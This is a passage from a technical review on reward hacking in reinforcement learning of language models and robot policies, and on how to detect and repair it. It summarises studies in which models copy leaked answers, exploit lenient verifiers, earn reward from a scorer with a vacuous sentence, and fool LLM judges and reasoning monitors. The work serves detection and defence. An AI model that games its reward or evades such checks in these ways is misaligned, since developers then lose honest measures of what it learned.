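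The scores did not change because the classifier did not flag these prompts, so they show that it can recognise suspect prompts, not that the neurons are harmless to reasoning. A separate experiment is more informative because it scaled the neurons on every prompt. Scaling them down in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the leaked data by 3.8 points, and scaling them up raised it by 4.4 points. Neither had a consistent effect on fresh problems. This is good evidence that the neurons play a causal role, but a change of about 4 points leaves most of the 21.4-point gain unexplained.

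### What "true minus random" measures

Gao (2026) argues in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* that subtracting the gain under random rewards from the gain under true rewards gives a biased estimate of what the reward contributes. If random rewards raise the score by 21.4 points and true rewards by 29.1, some of the 7.7-point difference would also appear without an answer key, from rewarding the most common answer in each group. This makes the policy more consistent, which helps when its usual answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

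Gao splits the accuracy gain from true rewards into three parts: what random rewards add to the untrained model, what majority-vote rewards add beyond random ones, and what true rewards add beyond majority-vote ones. "True minus random" combines the last two parts, but Gao credits the true reward only with the third. The first three rows below come from his simulator, which lets him set how often the model's most common answer is right. The last row applies the same split to the results of Shao and colleagues, who took their majority-vote labels from the starting model instead of from each training group.

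| Case | Random minus untrained | Majority minus random | True minus majority | True minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, usual answer right 20% of the time | −0.3 | −7.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| Simulator, 50% | 0.0 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 |
| Simulator, 80% | −0.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | 21.4 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

The simulator supports Gao's main point that similar values of "true minus random" can reflect mostly the answer key in one model and mostly consistency in another. Whether this counts as bias depends on the question being asked, because the subtraction correctly measures the effect of replacing random rewards with true ones.

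But random rewards have no effect in the simulator, whereas they account for most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain, so the simulator doesn't reproduce the original puzzle. Gao's conclusion that consistency explains 98% of the difference for "Qwen-Math-like" models describes a simulated model, not Qwen2.5-Math-7B. He also trained two real models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Majority voting added 4 points for one and subtracted 2 for the other, but the test had only 50 problems, so the scores changed by two problems and one problem respectively.

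Subtracting the gain under random rewards from the gain under true rewards can also mislead if the two rewards raise the score in different ways. Under both, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code at first. Under true rewards, it later wrote less code as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, while under random rewards the amount of code only increased. The 7.7-point difference may therefore understate what the model learned from the answer key.

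### Controls for a rise in score

A benchmark score can rise after training even if the reward was uninformative or the policy did not learn the task. A run with random rewards tests whether the reward was informative. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control, along with tests on several families of models. A benchmark newer than the model tests whether the policy learned the task, since the model cannot have memorised its problems.

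The two controls work best together. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models in the study, true rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. So the model did learn something from the answer key, but the effect barely showed on MATH-500, a familiar benchmark. New benchmarks are often small, though, and on one with 30 problems, each correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

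Developers also need a fair score for the untrained model to compare against. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that meaningless Latin placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovered this loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

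Three groups have seen gains under random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the effect is not limited to one laboratory. MATH-500 is clearly a poor test of what this model has learned. The cause of the gains remains open, because different groups got opposite results when they compared runs with and without clipping, and Chen and colleagues' evidence for gains beyond Qwen also comes mainly from MATH-500. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the clipping comparison over many seeds, with both prompts, on new problems that the model already tends to solve by a reliable method.

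## Tests that tell the two failures apart

A control run with random rewards can show that a reward carried no information, but it doesn't locate the fault in a run that went wrong. To find the fault, developers can change one thing at a time. They can first rescore the same policy outputs with a different scorer, where a drop in the score shows a reward error. If the score instead drops when they keep the scorer and change the inputs, the policy has learned a spurious pattern.

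### The procedure

In the scorer test, developers sample the finished policy's responses to its training prompts and score each one twice, once with the training scorer and once with a better one, such as a longer set of unit tests or a careful human marker. The responses are the same both times, so any difference in scores must come from the scorers. Helff and colleagues' check on renamed puzzles is a test of this kind, since it applied stricter marking to the same answers.

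In the input test, developers change only the feature they suspect, have the policy answer again, and mark the new answers with the training scorer. In the maths run with leaked answers, they would change the identification numbers and keep the problems and answer key the same.

| Same outputs, better scorer | Changed inputs, same scorer | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Score holds | No fault found, for this scorer and this change of inputs |
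| Score falls | Score holds | Reward error, which the policy can exploit on the changed inputs too |
| Score holds | Score falls | Learned pattern: the rewards were right, but success depended on the feature that changed |
| Score falls | Score falls | Both failures, or a reward error that depends on the feature that changed |

A good result on the input test is weak evidence until the scorer has also passed its test. A policy that has found a phrase the scorer overrates can use it on any prompt, so its score stays high under almost any change of inputs. The earlier two-term split does not have this problem, because it measures performance on new inputs with the true reward.

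When both scores fall, developers should also run the better scorer on the changed inputs. Suppose a judge overrates answers that agree with the user's stated opinion. It gives the policy 0.9 on prompts that contain an opinion and 0.7 on the same prompts without one, while a better scorer gives 0.5 and 0.7. Both tests show a drop, but the answers to the changed prompts are better, so the reward error explains both drops. If the better scorer's average had also fallen on the changed prompts, the policy would have learned a spurious pattern as well.

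Developers should also run the scorer test on the starting policy's responses to find out whether the judge was biased from the start or has become unreliable.

### One dataset, two loopholes

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* planted both kinds of fault in the same maths data. The study trained language models, including Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, on 24,379 hard problems. In some runs, the correct answer appeared before the question, where it looked like the problem's number. In others, the questions were clean, but the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. A model counted as exploiting a loophole once it earned more reward than its counterpart trained on the same problems without either loophole.

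Giving the copying model a wrong number to copy made it fail, which confirmed the first exploit. Repairing the verifier confirmed the second, in which a model answered with negative numbers. Swapping the tests would have missed both exploits, because the repaired verifier accepts a copied answer, which is correct, and the faulty verifier rewards a negative number on any problem it marks.

Replacing the number with a wrong one is a stricter test than removing it, because copying then gives a wrong answer. If the number is removed, a model that copied it before may solve the problem instead.

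Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, repeated the leaked-answer run with a 3-billion-parameter model. The trained model answered 67.9% of test problems correctly with the leak in place. Its score was 5.7% when they counted only answers that passed the counterfactual test, compared with 48.4% for a model trained on clean prompts. The model trained with the leak therefore missed most of the skill it would have gained from clean prompts.

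A single retry can mislabel an honest answer, though. If a model ignores the number and solves a problem on 60% of its attempts, it fails 40% of its retries, and each failure after a success looks like copying. Developers need several attempts at each version, or the same test on an honest model, to see how many failures happen by chance.

Two signals that are easier to measure did not distinguish the exploiting model from the honest one. With the leaked answers, the length of written reasoning changed in similar ways for both models. KL divergence from the starting policy also rose in parallel, so a KL alarm would have flagged both models or neither.

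### Detecting exploits without knowing the loophole

To run a counterfactual test, developers must either suspect a particular feature or have a better scorer. Other methods look for suspicious responses without requiring either.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* relies on the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. In one experiment consistent with this, a 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn the exploit when the leaked number was replaced with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. The model still ended near full reward, even when the calculation had three steps.

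Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and makes it answer immediately. On maths problems they sample five answers at each point and record the share that earns the training reward. They plot this share against the percentage of the reasoning that the model was allowed to keep, and the area under the curve is the response's score. An invented example shows the difference:

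| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Model that solves | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is above the starting policy's average. In the experiments, the score rose sharply once a model began to exploit a loophole, but stayed flat for models that did not exploit one.

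The researchers measured detection by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that really exploit) and recall (the share of exploiting responses that the method flags). For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers throughout, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on code. Much larger language models that read the written reasoning for signs of exploitation levelled off near 0.7 on maths and stayed below 0.1 on code. TRACE also quickly rose above 0.8 when only part of the maths data had a loophole, either a leaked answer in about 25% of problems or the faulty verifier on 50%.

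But TRACE doesn't tell the two failures apart, because it uses the training reward. Its score rises whenever that reward is too easy to earn, whether the fault is in the question or in the verifier. A high score is a reason to run the counterfactual tests on that response.

The researchers also tried to identify the loophole from the scores. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model correctly identified the leaked numbers. However, the researchers had already told it in the prompt that exploiting cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method can find an unknown loophole.

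TRACE has other limits. It can't score a model that writes no reasoning, as happened with one small model trained on code. A model that reaches the answer early and keeps writing gets a high score even if it is honest. If the starting policy already uses hints, the threshold is too high. The researchers also expect the score to become unreliable if training penalises high scores.

Wang, Pham and colleagues instead compute the gradient for each response, which is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. Responses that come from the same strategy should have similar gradients. A full gradient is far too large to compare, so they compute it only for a small set of parameters added to five of the model's layers, compress it with a random projection and scale it to length one. They call this vector a fingerprint.

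A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is exploiting. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert. Let $d_h$ and $d_n$ be a fingerprint's squared distances from the centres of the exploiting and honest groups. The response's score is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_n}}$$

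A fingerprint at distances 0.3 and 1.3 scores 0.73, and one midway between the centres scores 0.5.

One task, AR-LSAT, had no planted loophole. It consists of multiple-choice logic questions, and a policy can earn reward by always guessing the letter that is most often correct in the training data. The answer key is right, so there is nothing in it to correct. Shuffling the options so that every letter is correct equally often would be an easy input test. With five options, a policy that always picked a letter that used to be right 30% of the time would fall to 20% accuracy.

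Wang, Pham and colleagues did not shuffle the options. They asked GPT-5 to judge whether each response's reasoning was consistent with the correct solution, and used its verdicts as the truth. The approximate F1 scores were:

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Truncated reasoning (TRACE) | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice logic | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Code with a leaked solution | 80% | 60% | 10% |

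The logic row therefore measures agreement with GPT-5. The comparison also favours the fingerprints a little, because the expert saw 32 examples and the other two methods saw none. On maths with leaked answers, the fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 53% and the language model 43%. They became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were exploiting, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. Counts of characters, words and sentences did not clearly differ between exploiting and honest responses, consistent with the earlier finding about length.

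### Auditing the reward during training

A scorer test on the finished policy doesn't show when an error arose. Developers who have an answer key can grade responses against it throughout the run and log the results without training on them. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the key. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 responses per problem, and graded all 25,600 responses in each run against the key.

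The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run. For a second judge, which used the same model but took its scores from next-word probabilities, the gap was 0.09 to 0.13. A constant gap does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average removes it. A reward that rises relative to accuracy during training is a warning sign, although, as the formula for noisy scores showed, noise alone can widen the gap.

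Logging rankings is therefore useful too. In groups with only one correct answer out of eight, the first judge gave that answer the highest score 59.3% of the time and the second judge 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The audit's findings matched the results on new problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the first judge as the reward and to 76.9% with the answer key, while random rewards gave 72.8%. Responses grew from 837 to about 1,050 tokens under both the judge and the answer key, so treating growing length as a sign of exploitation would have raised a false alarm.

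A second run used only the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge was overconfident on these problems: its average estimate was 0.28, while true accuracy was 0.17. The logged share of wrong answers judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the policy was not learning to exploit the judge, though a single check at the end might have looked like degradation. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the problems being harder than those they had used to calibrate the judge. Their employer built the judge, and each result comes from one run.

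Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Almost all the published rates they found came from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect audits on fixed sets understate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit, but they knew of no direct measurement of this during reinforcement learning.

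### Rephrasing outputs and rescoring them

Developers can also reword a response while keeping its reasoning, the question and the scorer the same. The score should not change. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward climbed above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. They then took the policy's responses to the 2025 problems and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics:

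| Responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest is not evidence of better reasoning, since the policy was still getting nearly every training problem wrong. The test detects only reward that depends on wording, so at least 43% of the gain came from the scorer's errors.

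Before training, Tiwari and colleagues ran the same test on existing solutions from a benchmark, and rephrasing them lowered the scores by only 0.02 on average. They used a larger version of the reward model, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the pattern of reward-model degradation.

Another process reward model had resisted attempts to inflate its scores with optimised strings of text. In training, the policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and its accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The reward model looks for the first mistake, and that sentence contains none. Rephrasing the sentence would probably leave its score high, but comparing the output with the answer key exposes the failure at once.

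### Comparing with the model before reinforcement learning

Some failures in a trained policy predate reinforcement learning. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a measure to separate these from failures that training rewarded. They studied models that answer questions about images and should refuse only the risky questions. One of their rewards scored almost only the answer's form and strongly favoured refusing.

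One test compares two rates. The first is how often the trained model's answers exploit the reward. The second, called the newly rewarded failure rate, is the same rate among only the prompts on which the trained model earned more reward than its predecessor. Suppose the trained model answers 1,000 prompts and exploits the reward on 400 of them. Suppose also that reward rose on 500 of the prompts, and that 300 of those now have exploits. The overall rate is 40% and the newly rewarded rate is 60%, so the gains in reward are concentrated on the failures.

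Yao and colleagues found that the newly rewarded rate was the higher of the two for both their smallest and largest models (2 and 32 billion parameters), under the crude reward and under one that compared answers with a reference. They conclude that training actively created failures. Their measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't check whether the earlier model's answer to the same prompt was also an exploit. Marking both answers would settle it. Another difficulty is that the marker was a model from the same family as the models they trained, and such a marker can miss some exploits.

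### When no trusted scorer exists

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so in practice a scorer test replaces one imperfect judge with another, which may make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also fooled the stronger gold judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. A scorer test with that gold judge would have shown no fault.

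Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judges add. He gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority verdict of 100 people as the truth. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

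independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions. If the judges were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People often disagree about these questions, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible, but Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a benchmark of preferences between responses.

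Choosing judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. If two judges each err on 10% of responses with a correlation of 0.42, the second errs on about 48% of the responses the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is substantially higher among more accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base architecture.

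Using a different kind of judge may not avoid shared errors either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a decision model, which gives probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing a verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. Mixing strong and weak judges looks more promising. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83.

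This makes one result of the scorer test more informative than the other. If a second judge scores the same outputs much lower, at least one of the judges is wrong, and people can read the disputed outputs to find out which. If the second judge agrees, the developers have learned little.

### When success and failure rise together

Even a trusted measure of success can hide a reward error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has completed the instructed task, while the simulator recorded what actually happened.

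| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in opening the wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The true reward, measured as success, rose during training, so the usual sign of overoptimisation was missing, and developers who tracked only success would have thought the run was healthy.

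Robometer had also passed an accuracy check, in which it scored a random success above a random failure 85.0% of the time on the starting policy's attempts. But it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of the failures. Successes outscored the other failures, in most of which the robot made little progress, about 91% of the time, which brings the overall figure to about 85% (0.17 × 53.9 + 0.83 × 91).

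Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common because each scored above the starting policy's average. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while all attempts together averaged 0.32, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both. Light training can make a policy more sycophantic for the same reason.

In a counterfactual test of the scorer, Robometer, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place after each attempt, then re-rendered the images and scored them again. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, so most of their original score had come from moving the wrong drawer. Training on the re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. On a physical robot, three policies trained with the original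 Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.8% for three policies trained on the re-rendered images.

Developers can also compare average scores as a check before training. They run the starting policy and label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If wrong-object failures can replace any other attempt, they compare the average score of those failures with the overall average. In a second task, stacking one of two cubes, the policy chose mainly between the cubes, so the comparison was with successful stacks. The check flagged one of three cube arrangements, where wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% during training. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero.

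The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made it before training in seven of them. However, they tested only two simple tasks, and people can count "wrong drawer" only after someone has thought of it as a category.

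## Which remedy reaches which failure

Luo and colleagues could repair their robot's training by correcting the images because the fault lay in the reward model, Robometer. If the robot had trained in more kinds of kitchen, Robometer would probably still have rewarded it for the wrong drawer. Most repairs act on either the reward or the training data, so a repair can work as designed and still not fix the failure.

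### Refitting the reward model to old comparisons

A frozen reward model fits responses from the starting policy, while training needs good scores for responses from a changed one. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this covariate shift without buying new labels. They refit the reward model to the same preference pairs, but count a pair more heavily if the current policy would be likely to write it. The weight of a pair is

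$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^1$ is the starting policy, $\pi^i$ the current one, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. How often a prompt occurs and how people judge the pair do not depend on the policy, so both cancel. The weighted average loss on old pairs then equals the ordinary average loss on new pairs, and with enough data the refitted model approaches the best available parameters for the current policy.

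Reweighting old pairs to match the current policy can require a great deal of data. In the earlier example of a reward model that awards a fixed number of points per worked example, suppose one old pair in 10,000 compares three examples with four, and the current policy writes such pairs half the time. Each of these old pairs gets a weight of 5,000. A data set of 30,000 old pairs contains about three of them, and those three carry about half the total weight. Accordingly, Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

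For language models they flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write then has a weight of about 0.9 instead of almost zero. They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and reset the network that estimates PPO's baseline. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. A gold model with 8 billion parameters then compared the results with reference answers:

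| Task and policy | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, three stages with refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The recipe clearly helps on summaries, but the weights may not be the reason. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full recipe won 71.7%. Moving the KL reference point without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Giving the weights more influence didn't help, as the win rate was 72.2% with a power of 0.03 and 74.3% with 0.001. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO never matched the recipe, so looser regularisation alone doesn't explain the gain. The evidence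 for the recipe is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it.

Huang and colleagues feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model through a small added layer. After each policy update, they retrain only that layer and the final scoring layer, without collecting new labels or reweighting old ones. For every prompt, they treat the response that the reward model currently scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. This raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0%, and by 2.9% to 6.1% on a version that controls for length. But the labels come from the reward model's own scores, so if it already ranks a flattering answer first, each update increases that answer's lead. The method can sharpen a ranking that is mostly right, but it cannot detect errors the reward model already makes.

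### Lowering scores that look unreliable

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and distrust some of its scores. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Two invented responses show the difference:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
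|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar | 3.0, 0.2, 2.6, 0.4, 1.8 | 1.60 | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The mean favours the unfamiliar response because two models overrate it badly, and the two cautious rules favour the familiar one.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% when labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. There was no overoptimisation with the cautious rules, but there was when the ensemble's scores were averaged and the labels were noisy. Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2.

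An ensemble of reward models can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models share some errors regardless of seed, and an ensemble's members would agree on those. When Dai and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of four reward models, overoptimisation persisted.

Dai and colleagues' method uses the scorer's next-token predictions to recognise unfamiliar text and acts on that text directly. During PPO, a second network estimates the future reward from every partial response. Wherever the policy has written a token that the preference data do not support, the method replaces that estimate with the lowest possible value. It leaves the estimates for supported tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. In their experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter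 policy and three sizes of reward model, gold reward kept rising throughout, while KL penalties of several strengths failed at smaller distances from the starting policy. A KL penalty restricts the policy's movement in every direction, including those in which the reward model has plenty of data.

The method inherits any bias the reward model has on familiar text. Long or flattering answers consist of ordinary tokens, so the method would not discourage them. Dai and colleagues also leave open what should happen when the prompt itself is unlike the preference data, in which case every response to it may be unfamiliar.

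### New comparisons in rounds

Fresh judgments of the policy's current responses are the most direct repair. Developers alternate between training the policy for a while and collecting new comparisons for a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, to predict how much this should help. They assume that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, that the distances add up, and that the coefficients stay the same. Each round then gains $(d/k)\,(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k))$, and all $k$ rounds together gain

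$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The rounds add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. They do not change the $\alpha$ term, so by Gao and colleagues' interpretation they do not reduce the loss from ordinary noise in the scores.

Setting the slope to zero puts the new peak at $d = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. That is $k$ times as far out as before, and the highest gain is also $k$ times as large. For the illustrative coefficients used earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$:

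| Rounds | Gain at a distance of 2.72 | Best distance | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 5.44 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 10.87 | 5.44 |

Gains can't keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds and below some minimum distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using eight random seeds for most set-ups. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and turned negative. With the best set-up, gold reward stayed positive in later rounds even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and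 gold reward narrowed each round. Improvements flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

In that best set-up, the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and every round restarted from the original policy. Continuing from the latest policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula describes, worked worst. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and in the third and fourth its average gold reward never rose above zero. An overoptimised policy has also lost much of its variety, so a better reward model has few good responses left to reinforce. Restarting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had collapsed worst did not recover.

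This doesn't refute the formula, which divides one run into short pieces, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained past the peak in each round. Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, and their win rates on summaries were higher with three stages than with two. Each round should therefore stop before gold reward falls, but stopping in time requires the same judgments that rounds are meant to limit.

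### Training cases that break the pattern

When a policy has learned a spurious pattern from correct rewards, the remedy is to train it on cases where following the pattern earns less than doing the task. In CoinRun, a few per cent of such cases were often enough, but in other games ordinary training needed about 10%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way of finding these cases when they are rare and repeating them in training.

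Regret is the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the policy gets there. Ordinary training minimises average regret over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax training minimises regret under the worst mix an adversary could choose, which amounts to minimising it in the level where it is highest. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level and have zero regret in all of them. A policy whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero will have average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ however the mix of levels changes.

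In the earlier example, the mouse that always ran to the corner lost at most 0.02 points on average when the cheese was elsewhere in 2% of the mazes. But its regret in one of those mazes is above 0.8, so minimax training could produce this behavior only if it stopped 0.8 points short of the ideal.

In practice the adversary is a program that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. One version stores only levels produced by ordinary sampling, and another also makes small random edits to stored levels. With a 1% share of separating levels in the corner maze, agents trained with every version learned to find the cheese. When the editing version used exact regret, calculated by a program that solves each level, its agents learned the right goal in all three games at every share of separating levels tested, down to 0.001%.

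Exact regret is rarely available. The usual estimate subtracts the agent's current average reward in a level from the best reward any attempt has earned there. In the game with keys and chests, the adversary's estimate was too low where chests were rare, because the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck. The editing version then did worse than ordinary training. If separating levels never occur, the program has nothing to store, and in that case only edits that could create such levels prevented the failure.

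### Keeping shortcuts out of the training examples

Developers can also stop reinforcing responses that rely on a shortcut. Wang, Pham and colleagues did this with the gradient fingerprints they use as a detector. They stopped reinforcement learning before exploits took over and sampled new responses to the training problems. They discarded correct responses whose fingerprints looked like exploits, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining correct ones. On maths and code, the scores below count only answers that also stayed correct when the model was given a wrong hint.

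| Training | Maths with leaked answers | Code with leaked solutions | Multiple-choice logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to the end | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Stopped early, random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Stopped early, filtered by truncated reasoning (TRACE) | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Stopped early, filtered by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
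| Trained on clean problems | 48.4% | 36.5% | not defined |

Most of the recovery on maths came from stopping training in time. Selecting responses by fingerprint added 6.6 points and beat random selection by 5.1 points. On code, the other two selection methods left the model worse than it was at the start. Filter quality explains some of the difference. On maths, 88% of the responses kept by fingerprint passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% of those kept by TRACE.

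No filter worked nearly as well as training on clean problems, probably because a filter can keep only the honest solutions that the model already produces, and there may be none on the hardest problems. If developers know where the leak is, they should remove it. Filtering is more useful when they know only that something is wrong. It discards responses without correcting the reward or the inputs, so it could in principle help with either failure. Wang, Pham and colleagues tested it on leaks and on guessing, but not on a scorer that accepts bad answers.

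### A tighter limit on an ambiguous task

The mechanisms suggest what happens when developers choose the wrong repair. Suppose a maths model faces a hard problem with a leaked answer. It copies the answer in 5% of its responses, solves the problem in 1% and gets it wrong in the other 94%. Copied and solved answers both earn 1 point, so the best policy under a KL penalty raises both by the same factor:

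| Weight of the KL penalty ($\beta$) | Copied | Solved | Wrong | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5% | 1% | 94% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 5% | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 2.24 |

The penalty determines how many wrong answers remain but does not affect the ratio of copied to solved answers, which is five to one in every row. A better reward model would not change the ratio either, because the verifier already gives both kinds of answer the reward the designers chose for a correct answer.

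CoinRun agents and models trained on leaked answers learned the spurious pattern even though their rewards were correct, which is direct evidence that a better reward model would not have prevented it. The argument about the KL penalty is an inference from its formula, which treats each problem separately. A real network can carry a habit of copying from hard problems over to easy ones it used to solve, which is presumably why true accuracy on maths fell from 30.5% to 5.7% with further training. A tighter KL limit would have prevented some of that damage, as stopping early did, but it would also have held back genuine learning, since the clean run reached 48.4%.

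The limit would also be hard to set, since KL divergence did not distinguish copying models from honest ones in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*.

### More varied inputs for a faulty scorer

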